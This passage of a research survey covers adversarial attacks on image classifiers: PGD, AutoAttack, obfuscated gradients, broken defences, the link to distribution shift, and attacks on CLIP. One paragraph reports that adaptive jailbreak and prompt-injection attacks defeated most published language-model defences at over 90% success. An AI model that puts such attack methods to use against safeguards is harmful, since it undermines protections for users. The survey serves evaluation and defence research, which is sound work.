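and answers "panda" if the score is positive and "gibbon" otherwise. The picture has brightness values 153, 51 and 102, which become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 after division by 255. Its score is 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.85 = 0.15, so the classifier answers "panda", which is correct. The attacker has a budget of 8/255 and moves in steps of 3/255.

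1. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. For the standard loss ln(1 + e^(−s)), the gradient here is −0.46 × (2, −3, 1), or about (−0.93, 1.39, −0.46).
2. Only the signs matter for an ℓ∞ budget, because each pixel has its own allowance and there is no reason to leave any of it unused. The signs are minus, plus, minus, so the attacker darkens the first pixel, brightens the second and darkens the third, each by three brightness steps.
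3. If a pixel has now moved more than eight steps from its original value, the attacker brings it back to eight. This is the projection.
4. The attacker computes a new gradient at the new picture and repeats.

| Picture | Pixel values | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 153, 51, 102 | 0.150 | Panda |
| After one round | 150, 54, 99 | 0.079 | Panda |
| After two rounds | 147, 57, 96 | 0.009 | Panda |
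| Third round, before projection | 144, 60, 93 | −0.062 | (over budget) |
| Third round, after projection | 145, 59, 94 | −0.038 | Gibbon |

The search is unnecessary for a linear model like this one. A budget of ε can lower the score by at most ε × (2 + 3 + 1) = 6ε, so an attack can flip the answer once ε exceeds 0.025, or about 6.4/255. This proves that no attack with a budget of 6/255 can succeed.

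In a neural network the gradient changes from one picture to the next, and no such simple formula gives the answer. That is why PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇L) )

where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient at the current picture, and Proj is the projection. (The attacker is climbing the loss, and the word "descent" comes from treating this as going down its negative.) The method behind the doctored panda takes a single step of the full size ε.

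The extra steps make the attack considerably stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack by running PGD on the training pictures as it learned, a method called adversarial training. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Against this same network, with the same budget of 8/255, the one-step attack reduced accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD reduced it to 50.0%, and twenty steps reduced it to 45.8%.

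They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were all very similar. They conjectured from these experiments that no attack that relies on gradients would do much better than PGD at maximising that loss.

### What AutoAttack adds

PGD can fail for numerical reasons. Suppose the owner of the toy classifier multiplies its score by 1,000. Every answer stays the same, and a change of 6.4/255 still switches the answer from panda to gibbon. But the score of 0.15 is now 150, and the factor of 0.46 in the gradient shrinks to about 10⁻⁶⁵, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the classifier looks perfectly robust.

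Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this happening in a published defence. They identify the fixed step size of PGD as another weakness, since the best size differs between models and testers often choose badly. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls
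- the same method with a loss that doesn't change when somebody rescales the scores
- an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer
- a random search that uses no gradients at all

A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The variety matters because a defence that stops one attack often fails against another. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5% accuracy against the first attack on the list and 0% against the second, although both attacks had the same budget.

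Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers on defences, excluding those with random components. For all but one model, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of the published figure. RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as a common standard for comparing defences. By 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

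### Why a measured score is only an upper bound

An attack that makes the model misclassify a picture proves that the model can fail on it. If the attack fails, either no change within the budget would cause an error, or the attack missed one that would. Robust accuracy, the share of pictures still classified correctly under a stated attack, is therefore at least as high as the true worst-case accuracy.

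Ordinary test accuracy may be too high or too low by chance, but a larger test set shrinks that error. Running a weak attack on more pictures only gives a more precise estimate of the model's risk under that attack, which can be lower than its true adversarial risk. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A developer can improve the measured figure by making the model more robust or by making its failures harder to find, and can't tell from the figure alone which has happened.

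Many defences turned out to work by hiding failures. PGD needs a useful gradient, so anything that spoils the gradient defeats PGD. Athalye and colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients. One example is thermometer encoding, which replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, although many damaging changes still exist. Other defences alter the picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. Still others pass the picture through so many rounds of computation that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use.

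| Defence | Pictures and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy in the earlier test | Accuracy under a stronger attack | Retested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend, which "cleans" the picture first | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
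| A denoising network placed before the classifier | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.0% | 44.0% | Croce and Hein |

In the top and bottom rows, a network with thermometer encoding and adversarial training did worse than one with adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the developers of thermometer encoding had trained their network against a weak attack, so it never learned to cope with a strong one.

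Testers can check for signs of hidden gradients. White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, because an attacker who has the weights can always ignore them. Several small steps should do at least as well as one large step. If the perturbation can be any size, every attack should succeed every time, because the attacker can replace the whole image. A result that breaks one of these rules means the attack missed adversarial examples that exist.

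### The record of broken defences

A defence designed to stop known attacks needs testing against an attack designed to beat that defence. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows how it works and is limited only by the threat model. They tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness but had not proved it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and adaptive attacks fully circumvented six of these and partly circumvented the seventh. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, were as accurate under attack as their developers had claimed, though the claim for one was only about 15% accuracy.

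Researchers responded by testing their defences more seriously. They could also draw on new advice, including *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which warns that most papers proposing defences are soon shown to be wrong. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

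Adaptive evaluation has made less difference than one might hope. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from recent conferences, almost all of which had been tested against adaptive attacks, and circumvented every one using only known techniques. In most cases the defended network was no more accurate under attack than an undefended one. The developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out what would beat their own.

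Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. A month later Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a fully automatic test that lowered nearly every score they checked. The two positions are compatible, because Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. A low score proves that a defence is weak, but a person who has studied the defence might still break one that scores well.

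This record is more a reason to distrust high scores from a new defence than a reason to think that no defence helps. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their 100% success rate is not an estimate for all defences. But they reported on every defence they initially selected, so they didn't leave out any that held up. Adversarial training has lost only a few points of robust accuracy after years of stronger attacks.

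Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern in language models. They tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content it should refuse, and prompt injections, in which somebody plants instructions in text that the model reads for another person. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. With attacks adapted to each defence, Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against one defence rose from 2% with a fixed list of attacks to 96% with adapted ones.

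There were exceptions, including a filter called PIGuard, which held the success rate to 71%. Against another defence, MELON, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked and 95% when the attacker did. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of cases, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They also can't be compared with robust accuracy on images, because an attacker who writes text isn't limited to small perturbations.

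The near-zero figures came largely from fixed lists of old attack prompts. These lists were written before the defences existed, and every defence faces the same prompts. A score on such a list is an average over a fixed test set, and in that respect it resembles a score on ImageNet-Sketch more than it resembles adversarial risk. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters that do well on these lists, because such filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

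### Measures between the average and the worst case

Several measures search for failures but limit the attacker's choices. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) built the video tests mentioned earlier, in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, from 57,897 frames in 3,139 groups of nearly identical pictures. Scoring a model on the worst frame in each group, instead of one chosen in advance, lowered accuracy by a median of 16 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. Each group is small enough for the tester to try every frame, so the result is the exact worst-case accuracy on those groups rather than an upper bound.

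In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, adversarially trained networks did unusually well on two video test sets, with average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But they were less accurate to begin with. Among ResNet-50 networks, their relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, so an ordinary network would have classified more of the worst frames correctly.

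Worst-subgroup accuracy applies the same idea to kinds of pictures. The tester divides the test set into groups, such as tortoises on land and tortoises in water, and reports the accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy. If 95 of 100 tortoises are on land and the model gets all of those right and the other five wrong, its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-subgroup accuracy is 0%. With this measure, the tester can find only weaknesses that match a group somebody has defined.

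Another approach is to measure how often a random change causes a failure. The toy classifier has eight possible changes that move all three pixels by exactly 8/255, and only one changes the label from panda to gibbon. Someone worried about a noisy camera may accept a failure rate of one in eight, but an attacker will choose the change that causes the failure. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) train networks to withstand most changes instead of all. They argue that adversarial training gives up too much ordinary accuracy to guard against rare changes, and that their method avoids much of this loss with less computation. Accepting rare failures in exchange for accuracy is reasonable if nobody is looking for the changes that cause them.

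A certified bound is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the answer, as with the 6/255 budget for the toy classifier. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, since a picture may be safe even when the proof method can't establish it. An attack provides an upper bound, so the two together give a range for the true value. For one network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proven worst-case accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack brought its measured accuracy down to 93.96%. The true value is therefore within a range of 0.64 points. At the time, certified defences for harder pictures, such as those in CIFAR-10, were well behind adversarial training at large budgets.

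Research agendas have tended to treat rare events and attackers as separate problems, as *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* does. Its example of a rare event is a stop sign that a driver should ignore, such as one printed on a shirt, while its section on adversaries covers people who deliberately evade a detector. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, however, that the two problems might be unified, because a system built for the worst case may also cope better with rare events. The video results give this idea a little support, with the considerable drawback that the networks trained against attacks were less accurate overall.

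## Why a gain on one measure need not carry over to the other

A simple inequality links average-case and worst-case robustness, but natural shifts almost never meet its condition. If they did, a proof that a model is safe from attack would also guarantee something about its performance on sketches and new photographs.

### A guarantee in one direction

Suppose somebody makes a shifted test set by adding a change δ to each ordinary picture. If every δ belongs to the attacker's set S, and the right labels stay the same, then

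accuracy under the shift ≥ worst-case accuracy over S

If a model labels a picture correctly under the most damaging change in the set S, it labels that picture correctly under every change in S. Suppose a camera fault alters each brightness value by at most 8/255. If a network provably labels 60% of pictures correctly under any such change, it will label at least 60% correctly with the faulty camera. The guarantee needs a proof because robust accuracy measured with an attack can be higher than accuracy under the true worst case.

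High average accuracy doesn't guarantee high worst-case accuracy. The three-pixel classifier from the previous section kept the label "panda" under seven of the eight largest changes, so its accuracy over those changes is 87.5% on average and zero in the worst case.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found a far more extreme gap with artificial data. Their points lie on two spheres in a space of many dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network has to classify each point by its sphere. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports that a network trained on a million points made no errors on 10 million new ones, but that the boundary it learned was an ellipsoid which, along most of its axes, lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one. A random point's length is spread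 over all the axes, so the faults in the boundary tend to cancel. But an attacker can choose a point on one of the spheres that lies along a single bad axis, and the network will misclassify it.

Ordinary training does little to close such gaps. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* also describes an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a model only on adversarial examples, such as pictures of birds altered so that a network would classify them as bicycles, and vice versa. The model then did well on unaltered pictures, so the alterations must contain patterns that help to tell the classes apart, even though people don't notice them and an attacker can fake them with tiny changes. A network that relies on these patterns can become more accurate on average without becoming any harder to attack.

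Features that are fragile under attack need not be fragile in general. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that researchers define "nonrobust" features by their weakness to tiny adversarial changes, a definition that does not cover how well the features hold up under blur, noise or contrast changes.

### Why natural shifts fall outside the attacker's set

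A pencil sketch of a banana differs from a photograph of a banana by much more than a small change. Even two ordinary photographs are far apart by the distance measures used to limit attacks. An ImageNet picture at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Changing all of them by 8/255 moves the picture an ℓ2 distance of about 12, while *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures at about 130.

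Enlarging the budget until it covers natural variation would not rescue the guarantee, because the right label stops being fixed long before that. The same essay reports work by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who adversarially trained classifiers with ℓ2 budgets of up to 10 and then attacked them with budgets of up to 30. The attacked pictures changed human viewers' answers as well as the classifiers', while random changes of size 30 had no effect on people. So a budget of 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between pictures, lets an attacker change what a picture shows, and a classifier that kept its old answer would then be wrong.

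*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2025) argues that norm-bounded changes can't capture a wide range of natural variation, and proposes a different framework for training against it. With the usual perturbation budgets, accuracy under attack and accuracy on the natural test sets in this literature don't bound each other. A network could be perfectly robust to perturbations within 8/255 and still do very badly on sketches. It could also do well on sketches but misclassify every attacked photograph.

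### One error in a hundred, and the nearest one

For Gaussian noise, the relation between the two measures is exact, at least in a simple model. This noise adds an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to every number in a picture. The standard deviation σ sets the typical size of these amounts. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) considers a linear classifier, for which a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones.

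1. Let d be the ℓ2 distance from the clean picture to the boundary. An attacker who heads straight for the boundary finds the nearest error at distance d.
2. Noise moves the picture in a random direction, and only the part of the movement that points straight at the boundary matters. This part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many numbers the picture contains.
3. The noisy picture crosses the boundary when that part exceeds d. The probability is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t.
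4. Solving for the distance gives d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

An ImageNet picture consists of n = 150,528 numbers. If the noise has σ = 0.1, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, its typical length is σ√n, or 0.1 × 388 = 38.8. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, a classifier that gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong has its nearest error about 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
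|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 303 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 126 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 82 |

Cutting the error rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, would be a big achievement on any noise benchmark, but it moves the nearest error only from a distance of 0.23 to 0.31. To double the original distance, a developer would have to cut the error rate to roughly one in 600,000. These distances are tiny. Ford and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures by an ℓ2 distance of less than 5, choosing the changes to make the pictures look as different as possible, and people could still see almost no change.

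The gap comes from the number of dimensions. When random noise has length 38.8, nearly all of that length lies in directions that don't matter, while an attacker puts the whole perturbation in directions that do. In three dimensions, noise of the same size per coordinate has a typical length of 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the nearest error.

The two measures are still related, since in the formula each one determines the other. Ford and colleagues conclude that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two signs of the same weakness, and that nobody should be surprised to find adversarial examples so close. But a good average does not show that a classifier is safe. For this classifier, 99% accuracy in heavy noise implies that there is an error nearby.

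### How far the link with noise extends

Part of the result holds for any classifier, including neural networks, whose boundaries aren't flat. This part follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies of a picture wrong, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary attains this maximum, so no curved boundary can do better. With σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before that distance could exceed 5. However, the theorem covers only attacks that start from noisy pictures, not attacks on clean ones.

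For clean pictures, Ford and colleagues had to measure the distance to the nearest error. They took several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, found the amount of noise that made each network misclassify a picture 1% of the time, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance was close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained network departed from that prediction the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

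Individual pictures can fit the formula less closely. Noise with σ = 0.08 made one ImageNet network label a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

If the two weaknesses are the same, training against attacks should also help with other damage to pictures. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test pictures with synthetic alterations at five levels of severity.

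| Alteration | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| All alterations, average | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Contrast, most severe level only | 85.7% | 55.3% |

The average gain of 4.6 points combines large improvements on noise and some kinds of blur with large losses on fog and contrast. Fog and contrast alter the whole picture smoothly, unlike fine-grained noise.

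Resistance to attack does not always bring resistance even to random noise. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it resisted small ℓ∞ changes well. But when Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it scored 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. When they turned random pixels black or white ("pepper" noise), it scored 27.5% against 81.4%. The network had apparently learned to push each grey value towards black or white, which erases small changes but not large ones. This makes its behaviour far from linear, so the formula no longer applies.

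Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that worked by hiding gradients, including random resizing and the denoising network from the previous section's table, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. They suggest measuring accuracy in noise as an easy check, since anyone can do it without designing an attack. A defence that fails this check deserves suspicion, but the MNIST network would have failed it too, despite being robust within its budget.

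Gains can even fail to carry over between two versions of the same noise. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy pictures and tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise in a standard benchmark. The network scored 57% when they added the noise directly and 10% on the benchmark's published files, which contain the same noise after JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference the compression makes, and nobody chose it to fool the network.

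### Correlations across 204 models

The broadest evidence on natural shifts, as opposed to synthetic ones such as noise and fog, comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, which compares 204 ImageNet models. Taori and colleagues attacked the models using PGD with small budgets, at most 2/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2, and also tested them on 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather. They asked whether models with high effective robustness (accuracy beyond what their ImageNet scores predict) on these tests also had it on natural shifts. They excluded the standard models, which have almost no effective robustness by construction.

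A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 that a straight line through the data predicts nothing.

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single video frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single video frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

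On ImageNetV2, robustness to corruptions accounted for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness (the square of a 0.24 correlation), and robustness to attacks for well under 1%. On ObjectNet, the models that resisted attacks better did slightly worse. On the video frames, both kinds of robustness correlated moderately with effective robustness. The correlation was stronger for corruptions than for attacks, possibly because video frames often contain blur and compression. On ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues found that neither kind correlated with effective robustness.

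Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 differs by only a few points among the more accurate models, so chance could easily hide a weak relation between the two measures. The collection is also just whatever researchers had published by 2020, and a correlation across it can't show what adversarial training does to a given network. It still shows that a model's score under attack, on its own, is a very poor predictor of its effective robustness on new photographs.

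The same study contains exceptions. For example, adversarially trained models showed effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on the worst-frame video tests. Some transfer is expected here because, of all the natural tests, these come closest to the attacker's problem.

Gains on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, are harder to explain this way, because no small perturbation turns a photograph into a cartoon. Yet Taori and colleagues found that one adversarially trained model, which also had layers designed to filter noise from its internal features, gained 22.7 points of effective robustness on this set. It was 5.7 points more accurate on the renditions than its ordinary counterpart, so the gain was not an artefact of a low ImageNet score. Only models trained on extra data gained more, up to 29.1 points.

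Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* that adversarially trained models rely less on fine detail and more on shape, which may help explain this transfer. An artist who draws a banana keeps its outline and discards its texture, so a model that relies on outlines should have an advantage on ImageNet-R. If that explanation is right, the transfer occurs because this shift changes texture but keeps outlines, and we shouldn't expect it on shifts that change other things.

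### Training against attacks can increase reliance on backgrounds

The slightly negative correlation on ObjectNet has a possible explanation in Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They distinguish core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious ones, which merely accompany it in the training data. For a linear model with weights θ that predicts a number, the largest squared error an attacker can cause on one example is

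( |ordinary error| + ε · ‖θ‖ )²

where ‖θ‖ is the size of the weights, measured in a norm that depends on the attacker's. Adversarial training therefore rewards small weights as well as accurate predictions, and spreading a prediction over more features can make the weights smaller.

The sea turtles and tortoises from the beginning show how a gain in robustness to attack can reduce robustness to distribution shift. Suppose a model uses two features, shell shape and background, and each is +1 for every tortoise in the training data and −1 for every turtle. A model with weight 1 on shape and 0 on background gives each tortoise a score of 1, and so does a model with weight ½ on both. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget ε can lower the first model's score by ε, but the second's by only √(¼ + ¼) · ε ≈ 0.71ε, so adversarial training favors the second model. If a tortoise is photographed in the water,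 the background feature becomes −1. The first model still gives the tortoise a score of 1, but the second gives it ½ − ½ = 0, which doesn't indicate either class.

Under an ℓ∞ budget this advantage disappears, because the attacker can change both features by the full ε at once and so lower both scores by ε. The advantage returns if the spurious feature varies on a larger scale. If the background were +3 or −3, a weight of ⅓ on it alone would give the same scores, and the attacker could lower them by only ε/3.

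Moayeri and colleagues looked for the effect in 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half trained with ℓ2 budgets and half with ℓ∞ budgets. They first measured the ratio of each network's accuracy on shifted images to its accuracy on ImageNet. For images with noise or blur, which damage object and background alike, the ratio was about the same for all networks. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks.

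The ObjectNet comparison is weaker than it looks, because dividing ObjectNet accuracy by ImageNet accuracy doesn't fully control for ImageNet accuracy. The ResNet-101 in the comparison with CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 32.6% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 0.43. If we assume that ordinary networks fall on a line of slope 1 through that point, with both accuracies on the logit scale, a network with 60% on ImageNet should score about 18% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 0.31. Less accurate networks would therefore have lower ratios even without adversarial training.

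Tests that swap the background are more direct. ImageNet-9 has one set of pictures with backgrounds from the same class and another with random backgrounds. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy from the first set to the second, and one trained against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 5 lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger gap than their ordinary counterparts, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. On Waterbirds, which pastes land and water birds onto land and water scenes, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap. The evidence for a trade-off is therefore good for ℓ2 training but rather weak for ℓ∞ training, as the theory suggests.

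Moayeri and colleagues also showed the reverse effect. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red in five classes and slightly green in the other five, with some exceptions. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the trained networks withstood attacks on test pictures with the same tints. A developer who saw only the robust accuracy would take this for progress. But a network that relies on the tint will do badly on pictures where the tint no longer matches the class.

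Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a wider test of 55 ImageNet models. Within a single architecture, adversarial training raised robustness to attack but lowered accuracy on most of the shifted test sets, while pretraining on large datasets clearly improved accuracy on shifted pictures. Robustness to attack also depended heavily on the architecture. After adversarial training, a Swin Transformer, which processes pictures in patches at several scales, kept more than 60% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

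Later theory suggests that the trade-off does not always hold. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on the result of Moayeri and colleagues and studies training data in which a spurious feature matches the class 95% of the time. It finds that under some conditions, adversarial perturbations improve accuracy when that match no longer holds. This fits the mixed results from real networks, which did better on renditions and worse on swapped backgrounds.

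Model size may also affect the two measures differently. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that more parameters than the training data requires can help a model under distribution shift. It also cites Hao and Zhang (2024), who show that models with "benign overfitting" are overly sensitive to adversarial attacks. Such models fit even the noise in their training data but still predict well on new data. Both results concern simplified mathematical settings, so they may not hold for a network like CLIP, but they give no reason to assume that extra parameters which help with shifted pictures will also help against an attacker.

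## What attacks do to CLIP, and what defending it takes

About a week after OpenAI released CLIP, Stanislav Fort set out to fool it, as he describes in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* (2021). He used the model as a zero-shot classifier on CIFAR-10, where it labelled 87.4% of the test pictures correctly. He picked a wrong label for a picture and followed the gradient, changing the pixels a little at a time to move CLIP's encoding of the picture towards its encoding of that label. CLIP typically gave the wrong label a probability above 90% within fewer than 100 steps, and the picture still looked much the same to a person.

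Changing the class names, which CLIP's user chooses, usually didn't break the attack. An aeroplane image that Fort had altered to match "frog" also matched "toad", and one altered to match "deer" also matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", though the attack carried over less often to vague descriptions like this one. The attack apparently moves the image's encoding towards the general idea of a frog or a deer, so rewording the prompts gives little protection. Fort set no perturbation budget, so his experiment shows that CLIP is easy to fool but not how often an attacker succeeds within a fixed limit.

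### One architecture, two kinds of training

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, measured this on the same CLIP models that they tested on natural shifts. They compared four of OpenAI's CLIP models with ordinary ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture, and also tested two larger CLIP models that have no ordinary counterpart. For the attacks they used 1,000 random pictures from ImageNet's validation set. The ResNet-50 pair gives these results:

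| Test | Standard ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 35.1% | 60.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2% | 35.5% |
| ObjectNet | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet-C (average of 15 corruptions) | 39.2% | 26.7% |
| BIM attack, white-box, 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| NES attack, black-box, 8/255 | 57.9% | 30.5% |

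CLIP does far better than the standard network on the renditions and clearly better on the sketches, although its ordinary ImageNet accuracy is 16 points lower. It does worse on the corruptions, mostly because it started lower, but also because it keeps only about 45% of its ImageNet accuracy under corruption, while the standard network keeps about 51%.

BIM, the basic iterative method, takes repeated gradient steps much as PGD does, and it reduces both networks' accuracy to almost zero. Their accuracies differ by 0.1 points, or one picture in 1,000. This is a floor effect: accuracy can't fall below zero, so the test can't show which network is easier to fool at this budget.

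Comparing the smallest change that fools each network avoids the floor. With BIM, the median smallest change is 0.001 for CLIP and 0.002 for the standard network, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest error, it is 0.0002 for CLIP and 0.0020 for the standard network, a tenfold difference. On the 0 to 255 scale that ordinary image files use, the DeepFool changes are about a twentieth of a step and half a step, which are too small for the file to record. An attacker who has to save the picture as such a file must change it by at least one whole step, which is more than either network can typically withstand.

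The tenfold difference may also overstate CLIP's weakness. The medians cover all the pictures, and CLIP gets about 40% of them wrong even without an attack. If misclassified pictures count as needing no change, they lower CLIP's median more than the standard network's.

NES gives a wider gap in accuracy, but it doesn't measure worst-case accuracy. It estimates the gradient from the model's output probabilities for many slightly altered copies of the picture. Wang, Jia and colleagues ran it for at most 20 rounds. The standard network kept 57.9% accuracy, yet BIM had found a damaging change of the same size for all but one picture in the sample. The true worst-case accuracy is therefore close to zero for both networks. The NES figures show that, on ImageNet, an attacker with a small number of queries and no access to the weights would find CLIP easier to fool. On CIFAR-10 the order is reversed,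 with 17.7% accuracy for the CLIP ResNet-50 and 1.1% for the standard one.

The vision transformers are a less reliable comparison. Wang, Jia and colleagues describe the standard ones as trained on ImageNet's usual training set, but their ViT-B/16 scores 84.2% on ImageNet, which suggests that it first trained on a larger collection. If so, the comparison no longer sets CLIP against a model trained on ImageNet alone. The standard ViT-B/16 is more accurate than its CLIP counterpart under NES (75.5% against 42.8%), but under BIM its accuracy falls to 0.7% and CLIP's to 0%. On CIFAR-10, the same standard transformer scores 91.1% under BIM, but DeepFool reduces it to 0% at the same budget, so BIM must have missed changes that fool the model.

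### Transfer attacks and a private copy of CLIP

The models rank differently again under transfer attacks. Wang, Jia and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a ResNet-152 and tested the other networks on them. Under MIM, a version of BIM that carries momentum from one step to the next, the CLIP ResNet-50 had 52.3% accuracy and the standard one 47.9%. The CLIP ResNet-101 was more accurate than its standard counterpart under all four transfer attacks, by up to 10 points. The standard transformers, however, were about 14 to 17 points more accurate than the CLIP ones.

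A change that fools a ResNet-152 tends to fool the standard ResNets too, probably because the ResNet-152 is a deeper version of them and presumably learned from the same pictures. A CLIP ResNet learned from other pictures in another way, and a transformer has a different architecture, so the same change may be less likely to fool them. A good score here may therefore depend more on which substitute model the tester chose than on the robustness of the model being tested.

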